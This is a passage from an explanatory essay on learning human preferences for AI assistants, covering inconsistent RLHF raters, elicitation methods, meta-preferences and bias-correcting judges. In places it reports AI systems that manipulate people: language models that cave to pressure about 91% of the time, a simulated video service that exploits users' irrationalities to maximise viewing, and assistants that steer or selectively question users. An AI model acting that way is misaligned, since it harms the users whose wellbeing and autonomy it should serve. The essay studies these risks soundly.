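A reward function fitted to the choices will rank A first, and one fitted to the ratings will rank B first. More data of either kind only makes the system more certain of its ranking. Slovic's explanation is that people build a preference on the spot from whatever considerations seem relevant, rather than consulting a complete ranking they already have. The form of the question affects which considerations seem relevant. Asking for a price may draw attention to the size of the prize. Wording also affects people's choices, which differ when they hear about a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% mortality rate.

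*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) uses this effect on purpose. The researchers wanted people's comparisons of paths through a task to fit a chosen model of what such comparisons mean, so they looked for question wordings that would push answers towards that model. Candidates included "Which path reflects better decision-making?" and "Which path has better immediate outcomes?". If we asked Maya to compare two evenings, the first wording would favour the early night and the second the feed. Whoever writes the question therefore partly decides whether to count what Maya wants at six in the evening or what she wants at midnight.

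### Tests on people who rate AI outputs

Reward models for chatbots depend on answers to questions like these. Wu tried the choice-blindness experiment on 50 paid raters, who each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. For four pairs, the next page labelled the response they had rejected as their selection and asked them to justify it. They objected to only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 raters objected to none. One rater praised a rejected response as "specific and accurate" even though it contained factual errors. As in the pupil experiment, some participants probably noticed swaps without objecting, since 40% showed some awareness of them.

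The experiment casts more doubt on raters' written justifications, which some developers also collect, than on their clicks. In ordinary rating work nobody swaps the responses, and the developer records the original click. The experiment therefore doesn't quite support Wu's conclusion that the preferences behind reward models are unstable.

Asking people the same question twice tests the reliability of their clicks more directly. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), raters preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of 75 repeated comparisons. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. The researchers therefore tested their models only on the strong preferences, though with so few repeats the difference between the two rates could be due to chance.

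At least two patterns of choice could produce 68% agreement. Leaving ties aside, raters might favour one response in every pair and choose it 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Or they might have a firm preference in 36% of pairs and pick at random in the rest, since 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68. In the first case, every click carries some information and the standard reward-model formula handles it well. In the second, almost two thirds of the clicks carry no information. Asking a third time wouldn't separate the two explanations, because both predict that raters will give the same answer all three times in 52% of pairs. If raters are asked four times, the explanations predict identical answers in 41% and 44% of pairs respectively, so telling them apart would take a great many pairs.

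Survey researchers call an answer with no opinion behind it a *non-attitude*. The political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that many people who answered the same political questions months apart gave essentially random answers. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar inconsistency in two collections of ratings of AI outputs and prompts. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Noise would mostly average out, so a shift this large suggests that inconsistent raters lean in a particular direction. The remaining raters aren't necessarily right, though. Two raters can each be consistent and still be answering different questions, since one may take "helpful" to mean informative and the other may take it to mean comforting.

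Developers may not notice the damage. When Wu flipped 10% of the labels in a training set at random, the smaller of two reward models lost only 0.9 percentage points of accuracy. Flipping 30% of the labels did far more harm when they belonged to the closest pairs, where raters are also most likely to waver.

Replacing the raters with language models has its own problems. Wu tested fifteen models, all from 2025 or earlier. Nine of them almost always corrected a false statement about which response they had chosen. But when the experimenter said the other response was much better and asked the model to reconsider, the typical model gave in about 91% of the time.

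### Choices at each step of asking

Designers can reduce these errors, but each remedy has a cost and leaves some failure in place.

| Remedy | What it costs | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about a particular occasion | Time, and an interviewer who doesn't lead | The person remembers the occasion but not the real cause |
| Ask in several forms and on several days | Several answers for each question | The person misunderstands consistently or always gives the respectable answer |
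| Compare answers with choices | Real options with something at stake | The two disagree, and nothing shows which to trust |
| Choose questions by expected information | A list of candidate explanations and a model of how people answer | The true explanation isn't on the list |
| Ask one short hypothetical question | Very few questions on each topic | The person mispredicts, or the wording shapes the answer |

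Asking Maya why she scrolls at night invites her to theorize about herself. An interviewer can instead ask what was happening when she picked up the phone last night, which gives her something to remember, and the guided interviews suggest that this helps. She may recall that she had just set her alarm for work, which would suggest that she scrolls to put off the next day rather than to catch up on the news. This is only a clue, because she also set the alarm on the other two nights.

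Ghafouri and colleagues recommend several consistency checks. Repeating a question weeks later can expose non-attitudes, rewording it can expose preferences that depend on the wording, and shuffling the options can expose raters who pick whichever comes first. On a fixed budget, asking every question four times would cut the number of different questions to a quarter. It makes sense to save the repeats for close or value-laden comparisons, since raters' preferences are probably stable when one response is clearly better.

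Inconsistent answers can still be useful. If Maya prefers the early night under every wording, but by very different amounts, the assistant can rely on the ranking and ignore the amounts.

Comparing reports with choices helps most when people have to give something up to make the choice. The phone users who gave up money to keep their screen-time limits provided better evidence that they wanted to cut down than a survey answer would have. If Maya says she wants to stop but turns down a free lock every afternoon, deciding whether to give her words priority over her behaviour requires a normative assumption.

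### Choosing questions by expected information

An assistant that can ask only a few questions should pick those whose answers will teach it the most. *Active learning* methods measure this by the expected information:

$$I = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_R\,[H(\text{answer} \mid R)]$$

H is the uncertainty, in bits, about the answer. The first term is the assistant's uncertainty before asking. The second is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if the assistant knew the person's reward function R. A good question is therefore one whose answer the assistant can't predict now but could predict if it knew what the person wanted.

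Suppose the assistant thinks it equally likely that Maya scrolls for the news or for time to herself. Both explanations predict that she'll choose the feed over sleep 80% of the time, so asking her to choose between the feed and sleep provides zero bits of information about which explanation is right. Suppose the assistant instead offers her a news digest or a quiet hour after dinner. She picks the digest 90% of the time if she wants news, and 10% of the time if she wants time to herself, so this question provides about 0.53 bits. But if she scrolls to put off the next working day, her answer will only favour one of two wrong explanations.

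Two papers from 2026 look for what earlier teaching left unclear and then ask about it. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a person shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee across a table. The person keeps the cup upright every time but passes a laptop at varying distances. Either they don't care about the laptop or they were too busy with the cup to attend to it. The model gives a path τ the probability

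$$P(\tau) \propto e^{\sum_i \beta_i w_i \phi_i(\tau)}$$

where φᵢ measures a feature of the path, such as its distance from the laptop, wᵢ is how much the person cares about that feature, and βᵢ is how much attention they paid to it. If βᵢ is close to zero, the demonstrations fit any value of wᵢ. This is the ambiguity between planner and reward function again, confined to one feature.

The robot simulates demonstrations in which people do and don't attend to each feature, and compares how much the feature varies in each case. It then tells the person which features it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations. In tests, these requests recovered the reward function better than random ones did. But a language model first decides which features are likely to matter for the task, so the robot may never ask about a concern that only one person has.

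*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) replaces the new demonstrations with comparisons between two paths. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-demonstrated features, discards its estimates for the unclear ones and ignores the irrelevant ones. It then picks the comparison expected to provide the most information. In simulations, this beat standard active learning by 13.0% on average after five questions, and by 30.8% in the best case.

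They also tested it on 12 people, sometimes adding an explanation that named the unclear feature and asked them to focus on it. The targeted questions and the explanations each improved the inferred rewards, and combining them helped more. But the researchers had told participants what the robot's goals were and shown them good examples, so the study tested whether people can communicate a goal they have been given, not whether they know their own.

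The explanations can also distort the answers. In the simulations with a single unclear feature, the explanations helped at first, but the results got worse after more questions. If people consider only the distance to the laptop, their answers don't show how to trade it off against keeping the cup upright. One participant wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others. If Maya's assistant told her to focus on the news when comparing two evenings, it would learn a lot about which evening has better news but little about how much she cares about the news.

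### One-step hypotheticals

Each question gives people something new to think about, so a long interview may change the preferences it is meant to measure. Armstrong proposes using *one-step hypotheticals*, which are short questions that people can answer straight away, without a long chain of reasoning or an unusual state of mind. *One-step hypothetical preferences* points out that we have few of our preferences in mind at any moment. Someone absorbed in writing isn't thinking about their taste in music, but can tell you about it if you ask. Similarly, translators know far more than they could list, and need a text in front of them to bring it out.

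The assistant could ask Maya a one-step question, such as "Would you rather have slept last night?" If it goes on to ask what her sister would think, whether an hour alone is selfish and what kind of person she wants to be, she may form an opinion she didn't have at the start. Armstrong warns that the risk of creating new preferences is greater when a system also acts on the preferences it infers, since it then has an incentive to steer people towards ones that are easy to satisfy. He would also give less weight to answers about extreme situations, where people's usual concepts may no longer apply.

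The restriction severely limits how many questions a system can ask. In *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, Armstrong (2019) suggests that a system could ask at most one or two questions about someone's attitude to a violin before the attitude changed and tainted any further answers. A commenter asked whether the original answer might be the tainted one. I find this objection persuasive, because people often understand what they want better after thinking about it. Limiting an assistant to one question stops it from talking Maya into something, but also stops her from noticing that her first answer was wrong. The assistant could record her first and considered answers, along with the questions it asked in between, but someone would still have to decide which answer to use.

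One-step questions also work best when the person already has an answer. Maya knows whether she would rather have slept last night. But she has never had an assistant that generates endless videos to her exact taste, so to say whether she would like one, she has to form a preference and predict her own reaction at the same time.

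## Deciding which behaviour counts as bias

Maya scrolls after midnight on eight nights out of ten but says it is a bad habit. An assistant that believes her will count those nights as lapses, while one that infers her values from her behaviour will ignore the remark. Observing more nights and asking her more questions won't show which assistant is right, because an assistant needs some reason to treat either the scrolling or the remark as the error.

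### Wanting not to want

Maya's remark expresses a meta-preference, which is a preference about one of her own wants. The standard example comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who in 1971 described an addict who craves a drug but also wants to abstain. This addict wants the desire to abstain to win, and when it loses, they feel moved by something other than themselves. Frankfurt contrasted this unwilling addict with a willing one, who has the same craving and is glad of it. Both take the drug, so an observer couldn't tell them apart from a record of what they took.

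Frankfurt held that the unwilling addict's wish to be free of the craving shows which desire the addict really identifies with. Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about a desire is still just a desire, so something else must give it authority. Counting a desire as a bias because the person disowns it is therefore a normative assumption in value learning. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, give other examples, such as the assumptions that moral values matter more than tastes or that an AI system should remove a person's unconscious prejudices and fears. They point out that people often aren't aware of such assumptions, and that writing out a full list by hand would be prohibitively complex.

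### Three grounds for calling a choice a mistake

One reason to discount a person's choice is that they disown the want behind it. People also call a choice a mistake because it rests on a false belief or breaks a rule the chooser accepts.

False beliefs are the easiest case. Suppose Maya scrolls until 1 a.m. because she thinks her shift starts at ten, when it starts at eight. If the assistant tells her and she puts the phone down, it has found a mistake without deciding anything about her values. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) gives a similar example from energy markets, where suppliers sell the same product at different tariffs. When the tariffs are complicated, customers often fail to pick the cheapest. We can reasonably call this a mistake, since nearly everyone would rather pay less for the same thing. But the example works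 only because the tariffs can be ranked by price, whatever customers think of them.

Broken rules are harder, because a rule can show that two choices conflict without showing which one is wrong. In a 1990 experiment that Infante and colleagues describe, students who could choose between a coffee mug and money put a median value of $3.12 on the mug. Students who already had the mug and could sell it back valued it at $7.12. Both groups could leave with the mug or with the same sums of money, so the two values ought to match, but the mismatch doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

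Another of their examples is closer to Maya's case. Workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later, and picked unhealthy snacks more often if they chose in the late afternoon than if they chose just after lunch. They were probably hungrier in the afternoon, which is no reason to want a different snack next week. But this doesn't show that the apple was the right choice and the Mars bar the wrong one.

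An unwilling addict may have made neither kind of error. They can know what the drug will do, take it consistently, and still disown their desire for it. If they didn't disown it, there would be no mistake to correct, even if the drug were bad for them. Infante and colleagues mention a parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate. The parent may be right about the child's diet, but the pleasure is real and the child isn't confused about wanting it. An assistant that locked Maya's phone for the sake of her health, when she was content to scroll, would be acting like that parent.

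### The Allais paradox

Behaviour counts as bias only if it breaks a rule the person accepts or follows a want the person disowns, so an assistant could ask people which rules they accept and which wants they disown. Psychologists and economists have tried this for decades with choices between gambles, where they can state the rules exactly.

The best-known case is the *Allais paradox*, which the economist Maurice Allais presented in the early 1950s. People consider two situations:

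- In the first, Gamble 1 pays $500,000 for certain. Gamble 2 has a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing.
- In the second, Gamble 3 has an 11% chance of $500,000 and otherwise pays nothing. Gamble 4 has a 10% chance of $2,500,000 and otherwise pays nothing.

Many people prefer Gamble 1 in the first situation and Gamble 4 in the second. Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, doesn't allow this combination. In the theory, a prize x has a utility u(x), and a gamble is worth the average utility of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. If u(0) = 0, preferring Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 means that

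$$u(500{,}000) > 0.10\,u(2{,}500{,}000) + 0.89\,u(500{,}000)$$

Subtracting the last term from both sides gives 0.11 u(500,000) > 0.10 u(2,500,000). Preferring Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 means exactly the reverse.

The statistician Leonard Savage, whose own theory rules out this pattern, chose Gambles 1 and 4 when he first met the problem. He then pictured each gamble as a draw from 100 numbered tickets. Within each situation, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble he takes, so only tickets 1 to 11 matter. Those tickets offer the same choice in both situations. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden recount in *Savage’s response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* that Savage convinced himself he had made an error. He switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. Switching from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 instead would have satisfied the rule equally well.

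In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would follow Savage. They had 29 people make choices like these, showed them an argument against whatever they had chosen, and let them choose again. Breaking the rule was still the most common pattern. The sample was tiny and no money was at stake, but *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) reports that newer experiments run to modern standards have confirmed the result. People who stick to Gambles 1 and 4 can also give a reason for their choices. Taking Gamble 2 means risking half a million dollars they could have for certain, whereas neither gamble in the second situation guarantees any money.

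### Changing the choice or dropping the rule

Slovic and Tversky's participants were responding to arguments that the experimenters had written. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, instead confronted people with conflicts between their own choices and rules they had said they wanted to follow. The main experiment had 110 participants, mostly students, and three stages:

1. Participants saw diagrams of six rules of rational choice and said, for each, whether they wanted it to choose between gambles on their behalf. Money depended on the answer, because the experimenters could later apply the rule and pay out the gamble it picked.
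2. They made 33 choices between gambles, taken from earlier studies in which people had broken the rules.
3. They saw each case in which they had broken a rule they wanted to follow. They could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or leave the conflict alone.

About 85% of participants wanted each rule, but wanting a rule didn't help them follow it. Those who wanted a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. What people did about the conflicts depended heavily on the rule. The rows below don't quite add up to 100% because a few people did both or made changes that still broke the rule.

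| Rule | Changed their choices | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the same choice every time | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Removing an option you didn't pick changes nothing | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| If you choose A over B and B over C, choose A over C | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Replacing a part that both gambles share changes nothing | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Mixing both gambles with the same third gamble changes nothing | 34% | 16% | 47% |
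| Choose the gamble with the better chance of reaching any given prize | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six rules | 47% | 13% | 37% |

When people resolved a conflict by changing only one side, they changed their choices 79% of the time. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that violations can be mistakes by people's own standards, but caution against generalising.

Their controls give a further reason for caution. They also offered participants the opposite of each rule, such as "if you choose A over B and B over C, choose C over A". Only about one participant in ten wanted any given opposite, but when those who did want one broke it and then resolved the conflict, they changed their choices to fit it 36% of the time. Some people evidently revise their choices because there is a rule on the screen. In an online follow-up with 500 people, participants changed their choices to fit the rule about mixing gambles,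 the one at stake in the Allais paradox, in 31% of conflicts, the same rate as for its opposite.

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the laboratory data, taking into account that each person had answered many questions. They found that people favoured only two rules over their opposites by a clear margin, the rule about removing an option and the rule about choosing A over C. A new experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for removing an option, though the effects were smaller. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may not notice when they have broken the more complicated rules, even when shown an explanation. People who leave a conflict alone can therefore be standing by both the rule and their choices, failing to see the problem, or tired of the task. Tiredness has some support as an explanation from a version where people had to pay $1 to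 choose for themselves, in which they left 33% of conflicts alone at the first opportunity and 65% at the last.

Herweg and colleagues changed the procedure and got a different picture. They suspected that nonsensical rules had made the sensible ones look more attractive, so they left them out. They also let participants revisit all their choices, whether or not these broke a rule. And they used gambles in which someone might have a good reason to break even the most obvious rules. In one pair, a number from 1 to 100 determines the prize:

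| Numbers | First gamble | Second gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 1–18 | €0 | €9 |
| 19–38 | €30 | €9 |
| 39–80 | €9 | €0 |
| 81–100 | €0 | €30 |

Both gambles have a 20% chance of €30, but the first has a 62% chance of at least €9 and the second only 58%. The rule in the last row of the previous table therefore favours the first gamble. But anyone who takes it and draws a 90 gets nothing and knows they could have had €30. In an older experiment with smaller prizes, 42% of 90 people chose the second gamble.

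Herweg and colleagues could clearly interpret some violations, because the participant either ended up following the rule or kept breaking it and rejected it. They classify about 70% of these as intentional and 30% as mistakes. These figures don't directly contradict the 79%, since the two experiments used different gambles and counted different people. Nielsen and Rehbeck could observe revisions only among people who had already endorsed the rule. But the contrast does show that people's verdicts depend on which rules they see and how the experimenter presents the conflict, so an assistant that collects verdicts will affect them in the same way.

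Suppose Maya accepts that the hour at which the assistant asks shouldn't change whether it locks her phone. She breaks this rule by asking for the lock in the afternoon and wanting the feed at midnight. It is worth the assistant showing her both choices and letting her revise either of them or give up the rule, because she may well see at once what she wants to change. However, the snack experiment suggests that her revision will also depend on the hour. If she reaches the same verdict at six in the evening and at half past midnight, the assistant has good evidence. But she may side with the lock at six and the feed at half past midnight, in which case her verdicts conflict in the same way as her original choices.

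### When guilt is the distortion

If Maya is making a mistake, it could be the guilt rather than the scrolling. Perhaps her hour to herself is worth being tired for, and she calls it a bad habit only because that is the respectable thing to say.

This account fits her choices as well as temptation does. Suppose scrolling really is worth 1.39 more to her than sleep and β = 1, so she scrolls on 80% of nights. When the assistant asks in the afternoon whether to lock the phone, guilt about saying no lowers the value of that answer by 2.04, so she keeps the phone unlocked only 34% of the time. The two percentages would be the same if Maya valued sleep more but counted delayed rewards at a third of their value.

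The assistant can examine the guilt on the same grounds as the scrolling:

- **False belief.** Maya may believe that late nights ruin her work the next day. If she rates each day without looking at when she went to bed, and the ratings turn out the same after early and late nights, her guilt rests at least partly on an error.
- **Broken rule.** She may feel fine after reading a novel until one in the morning. If she accepts that an hour of lost sleep costs the same either way, she can't consistently condemn only the phone on that ground.
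- **Disowned want.** She may wish that she could enjoy an hour to herself without feeling bad about it. That is a meta-preference too, and it is directed against the guilt.

These checks might instead show that the guilt is justified. The ratings could be much worse after late nights, or she could decide that the novel was a bad idea as well. Applying the checks only to the scrolling would be unreasonable, because that treats her disapproval as correct before anyone has examined it. After considering everything, she may still want both less time on her phone and less guilt. Neither wish is then obviously a mistake, and the assistant has to weigh them against each other.

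### Is there a true preference to find?

The discussion so far leaves open whether Maya has a true preference behind her scrolling and guilt. Economists have argued about this question in *behavioural welfare economics*, which tries to measure how well off people are when their choices are inconsistent.

A common approach, *preference purification*, is to identify a person's errors and then reconstruct what they would have chosen without them. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea of nudging people towards better choices, describe bad decisions as ones people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues object that this approach pictures a person as a rational agent inside a psychological shell that produces the errors, but nobody has described the psychology of the agent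 inside.

The snack experiment shows why this objection is serious. Even if the worker were not hungry, distracted or ignorant, it would still be unclear whether they would choose an apple or a Mars bar. Perfect information about the Mars bar doesn't determine how much they should care about pleasure and how much about health. Appealing to "complete self-control" doesn't help either, because it assumes that eating the Mars bar would be a loss of control. The same is true of Maya and the feed. Researchers also can't solve the problem by defining true preferences as whatever makes people happiest, because people's judgements of their own happiness depend on what they happen to be thinking about.

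Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to do without hidden preferences. They separate the options from *ancillary conditions*, features of the situation, such as the time of day or the wording, that may affect a choice without changing the options. An option x counts as better than y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. Bernheim says this defines welfare directly in terms of choice, without unverifiable assumptions about underlying objectives. The method also never overrules a choice that someone makes consistently.

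The criterion ranks neither of Maya's options as better, because she sometimes scrolls when she could sleep and sometimes sleeps when she could scroll. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that their criterion cannot rank everything and allow for refinements. The main one is to set aside choices made under an identified error, for example when there is independent evidence that the person misunderstood the options. If Maya misread the clock on six of the eight late nights, the assistant could ignore those six. This is a sensible way to deal with false beliefs. But to ignore every late night because she was tempted, someone must first decide that temptation is an error, which is the kind of decision the criterion was meant to avoid.

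*In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (Bernheim, 2021) answers Sugden's criticisms and describes limitations of Sugden's alternative, which judges policies by the opportunities they give people. Sugden still maintains that most work in the field relies on an inner rational agent. On the narrower point about cases like Maya's, I think the critics are right, because nothing in the evidence suggests that she already has a settled ranking of sleep and scrolling.

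Charlie Steiner, an AI safety researcher, starts from that conclusion in the essay *Goodhart*. People are physical systems, and several different descriptions of what the same brain wants can be acceptable. If so, the usual Bayesian procedure is mistaken to spread probability over candidate reward functions as though exactly one were true. Steiner proposes that an AI system should instead learn how people want to be modelled. Maya might want the assistant to treat her as someone whose plans at dinner count for more than her impulses in bed. Steiner thinks people can want an AI system to reason about them in a particular way without any deep justification, so Maya needn't prove that this is the correct theory of her mind.

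This proposal is circular, as Steiner accepts, because the system already needs a model of Maya to interpret what she says about how she wants to be modelled. If guilt shapes her opinion of her scrolling, it probably also shapes her instructions about how to interpret the scrolling. Steiner also lists as unsolved how to elicit such higher-order preferences and use them to change how a system learns. Even so, the proposal has an important practical advantage, because the assistant can ask Maya "which of these should I go by?" and she can answer without inspecting her true reward function, which she has no way to do.

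### A language model as the judge of bias

Developers who train reward models on thousands of comparisons can't hold a conversation like that about each one. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter and colleagues have a language model judge the comparisons instead. Where the standard method uses one fixed rationality parameter β, they give every comparison its own:

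$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(\theta - D)}}$$

D is the language model's estimate of the probability that a cognitive bias influenced the rater's choice. The threshold θ is the value of D at which β drops to one half, and k sets how sharply it drops. D depends on the rater's answer as well as the question, so a rater who avoids a trap keeps a high β. When the researchers made β depend on the question alone, the benefit disappeared.

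On the larger of their two datasets, they used k = 30 and θ = 0.4. β is then 0.998 for a choice with D = 0.2 and 0.002 for one with D = 0.6, so the formula works almost like a switch. A comparison with a β that low has almost no effect on the reward model.

Suppose three raters choose a biased answer and one chooses the correct answer. With β = 1 for everyone, the best-fitting reward is 1.10 higher for the biased answer than for the correct one. If the language model gives the three biased choices a D of 0.6 and the correct choice a D of 0.2, the best-fitting reward is instead about 5.6 higher for the correct answer.

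Horter and colleagues tested the method on two sets of questions designed to provoke cognitive biases. BRU has 205 multiple-choice questions covering eight biases, and CogBias has about 30,000 cases covering 30 biases, of which they used 29. A typical question describes Linda, a philosophy graduate who cares deeply about social justice, and asks whether it is more probable that she is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Most people pick the second, which can't be more probable than the first.

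For each question, the researchers paired the correct answer with one that reflected the bias. They didn't recruit raters. They simulated them, with three labels in favour of the biased answer for every label in favour of the correct one. They then trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train a language model, and measured how often that model gave the correct answer:

| Training | CogBias | BRU |
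|---|---|---|
| Fixed β | about 2% | 9–10% |
| β set for each comparison | 67.6% | 49.2% |

Before any of this training, the same language model answered 42.4% of the CogBias questions correctly. Ordinary training on biased labels therefore left it with almost no correct answers, while the new method raised its accuracy. On BRU, the new method scored 8.3 percentage points higher than the untrained model, but the test set had only 21 questions and the difference wasn't statistically significant. On CogBias, the new method's accuracy stayed above the untrained model's when the share of biased labels changed. It was 82.7% with equal numbers of biased and correct labels, and 53.5% with five biased labels for each correct one.

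The results depend on whether the judge can recognise the bias. On CogBias, the judge was a small model. It identified 21 types of bias with more than 85% accuracy, and results on each of these improved by over 80 percentage points compared with training at a fixed β. Results improved by at most one point on the four types where the judge's accuracy was close to chance. A larger model judged 98% of the BRU pairs correctly, so better judges should remove much of this limitation for fallacies like the one in the Linda problem.

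### When there is no answer key

Every question in these datasets has an answer that the researchers treat as correct, and they used those answers to set up the method as well as to test it. They chose k and θ to separate correct answers from biased ones. They also needed 20 labelled examples for each type of bias in CogBias, because for some types the judge tended to mark the correct answer as the biased one. The researchers used the labels to identify those types and reversed the judge's scores for them.

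Nobody has labels like these for Maya's nights. Suppose the judge gives her eight late nights a D of 0.6 and her two early nights a D of 0.2. With the same k and θ, the best-fitting reward for sleep is then 5.3 higher than for scrolling. If the judge instead attributes the two early nights to guilt and swaps the scores, the reward for scrolling is 8.1 higher. Her behaviour is the same in both cases, but the judge's scores determine which option has the higher reward, and both gaps are far larger than the 1.39 that her choices alone would suggest. On the Linda question, 20 labelled examples would show that a judge had its verdicts backwards, but without labels for Maya's nights, a judge with the same fault would look just as confident and nothing would expose it.

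How much of the method carries over depends on why the behaviour is supposed to be a mistake. The method carries over well when the reason is a false belief, since a language model can check whether a rater preferred an answer because of a factual error, and someone can check the language model. It carries over in part when the behaviour breaks a rule. A language model could notice that Maya condemns the phone but not the novel, though it would have to ask her which judgement she wants to keep. The method doesn't carry over when the person disowns the want behind the behaviour, because whether Maya disowns the scrolling depends on Maya, and psychology experiments with correct answers provide no practice in judging that.

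Horter and colleagues recognise that letting a language model overrule what people say risks paternalism. They reply that they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological research has shown people to be less rational. This defence is fair for the conjunction fallacy in the Linda question, but weaker for the tendency to favour immediate rewards, which they also list as a bias. Research shows that people's preferences change with time, but it doesn't establish which preference is right. The method also assumes that people hold true preferences which bias obscures. That assumption is harmless for a question about probability, but in Maya's case it again assumes an inner rational agent.

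In a practical sense, language models now supply the normative assumptions that observation can't. Given a description of Maya's evenings, a model will produce a fluent judgment about whether they are lapses. This may solve the problem that nobody can write the full list of assumptions by hand. But the judgment will reflect what people tend to write about phones and sleep, along with whatever the developers rewarded in training. Maya's guilt may have come from the same body of opinion, so a model's agreement with it is not independent evidence that her evenings are lapses.

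It would be better for the judge to point out possible mistakes and let the person decide whether they are mistakes. The assistant could tell Maya that her late nights look like lapses, or that her guilt seems to come from other people, and let her correct either claim at different times of day. Her answers could replace the 20 labelled examples. They would have all the weaknesses of people's judgments about gambles, but they would at least be about her.

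A judge that is good at spotting biases also creates a danger, which Gorman and Armstrong illustrate with a simulated video service. Each day it picks one of 1,000 videos, and the chance that a user watches to the end is

$$P(\text{watch}) = e^{-\Delta_R^2 - \Delta_p^2}$$

where Δ_R measures how far the video is from the user's preferences, and Δ_p how far its tricks, such as cliffhangers, are from the ones that work on the user. The two distances have exactly the same effect on viewing, but users benefit only when Δ_R is small and get nothing from the tricks. When the service knew both and tried to maximise completed videos, users watched 77% of its picks and ended up worse off than if they had done something else. When it always picked the video they would like best, they watched only about 46% but were better off. Gorman and Armstrong conclude that it is more dangerous for an AI system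 to know people's irrationalities than their values. If an assistant works out which tricks keep Maya awake so that it can discount them, the company that runs the feed could use the same list to keep her scrolling.

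## Combining conflicting preferences and meta-preferences

Suppose Maya's assistant has checked everything it can and found that she holds no false beliefs about her late nights. She has also looked at her conflicting choices and stands by all of them. She still wants to scroll her feed at midnight and to be rested the next day. She wishes she were less drawn to her phone and could stop feeling guilty about using it. The assistant can't dismiss any of these wants as an error, but at midnight it has to either lock the phone or leave it unlocked. It needs a rule for turning these conflicting wants into one decision.

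### Armstrong's procedure

Armstrong proposed a rule of this kind in a research agenda from 2019. The aim is a single *utility function*, which gives every possible outcome a score, for one person at roughly one moment. The procedure has five steps:

1. Find the person's *partial preferences*. These are comparisons that people make in their own heads between situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich or poor, or walking down an alley where they might get mugged or avoiding it.
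2. Give each partial preference a weight for how strongly the person holds it.
3. Group similar partial preferences, and extend each group to situations the person has never considered. A fear of muggers in one alley becomes a dislike of violence and theft anywhere.
4. Put the results on a common scale, multiply each by its weight and add them up.
5. Let meta-preferences raise or lower the weights, starting at the highest level and working down.

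The result is

$$U(x) = \sum_i w_i\, u_i(x)$$

where uᵢ(x) measures how well outcome x satisfies preference i, and wᵢ is the weight of that preference after step 5.

Step 1 gets around the theorem that behaviour alone can't reveal preferences by using the person's thoughts. Armstrong acknowledges that treating these thoughts as preferences is a normative assumption. An assistant can't read them directly, so it would have to rely on short questions that don't lead Maya into forming new ones. Step 3 also prevents double counting. If she expresses the same wish for time alone in five ways, it should count as one strong preference, not five.

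The procedure also corrects false beliefs. If someone wants to date a particular person only because they expect it to make them happy and respected, and that expectation is wrong, the procedure drops the wish for the date but keeps the wish for happiness and respect.

Armstrong knows that people don't have utility functions. He wants to build one because he expects other kinds of goals to drift until they become stable, and he would rather start from an adequate, stable set than leave the result to chance. Utility functions are also easier to carry over to new situations.

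Adding up the preferences should often produce compromises, since few preferences are exact opposites. Armstrong's example is an altruist with murderous tendencies, who could combine charity work with aggressive online games. But he doubts that addition suits preferences about what kind of person to be, which seem more fragile. For these he suggests a *smooth minimum*, a score that stays close to that of the worst-satisfied preference. Suppose one plan for Maya's week scores 9 for being a diligent colleague and 1 for being a good sister, while another scores 4 for each. Addition favours the first plan by 10 to 8, but a minimum favours the second by 4 to 1.

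### How many levels to count

Take just two of Maya's wants, with invented weights of 3 for scrolling and 2 for sleep. Scrolling wins. Now add her wish that the phone had less pull on her, as a meta-preference of strength m that multiplies the weight of scrolling by 1 − m. Sleep wins if

$$3(1 - m) < 2$$

which means that m must be greater than 1/3. At m = 0.5, the weight of scrolling falls to 1.5 and sleep wins. But Maya also doesn't want guilt to rule her life. If this higher preference halves m to 0.25, the weight of scrolling goes back up to 2.25 and scrolling wins again.

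She may have opinions about that preference too. In the table, each new preference halves the strength of the one in the row above it. The assistant calculates the effect on scrolling by starting at the highest level and working down.

| Highest preference counted | Final value of m | Weight of scrolling | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 | Scrolling |
| "I want the phone to have less pull on me" | 0.5 | 1.5 | Sleep |
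| "I don't want guilt to rule me" | 0.25 | 2.25 | Scrolling |
| "I don't want to use that as an excuse" | 0.375 | 1.875 | Sleep |
| "I don't want to second-guess myself so much" | 0.3125 | 2.0625 | Scrolling |

With these numbers, the winner changes at every level, however many levels are added. Asking one more question always reverses the assistant's conclusion, so a company that profits from the feed could have its assistant stop after the question about guilt.

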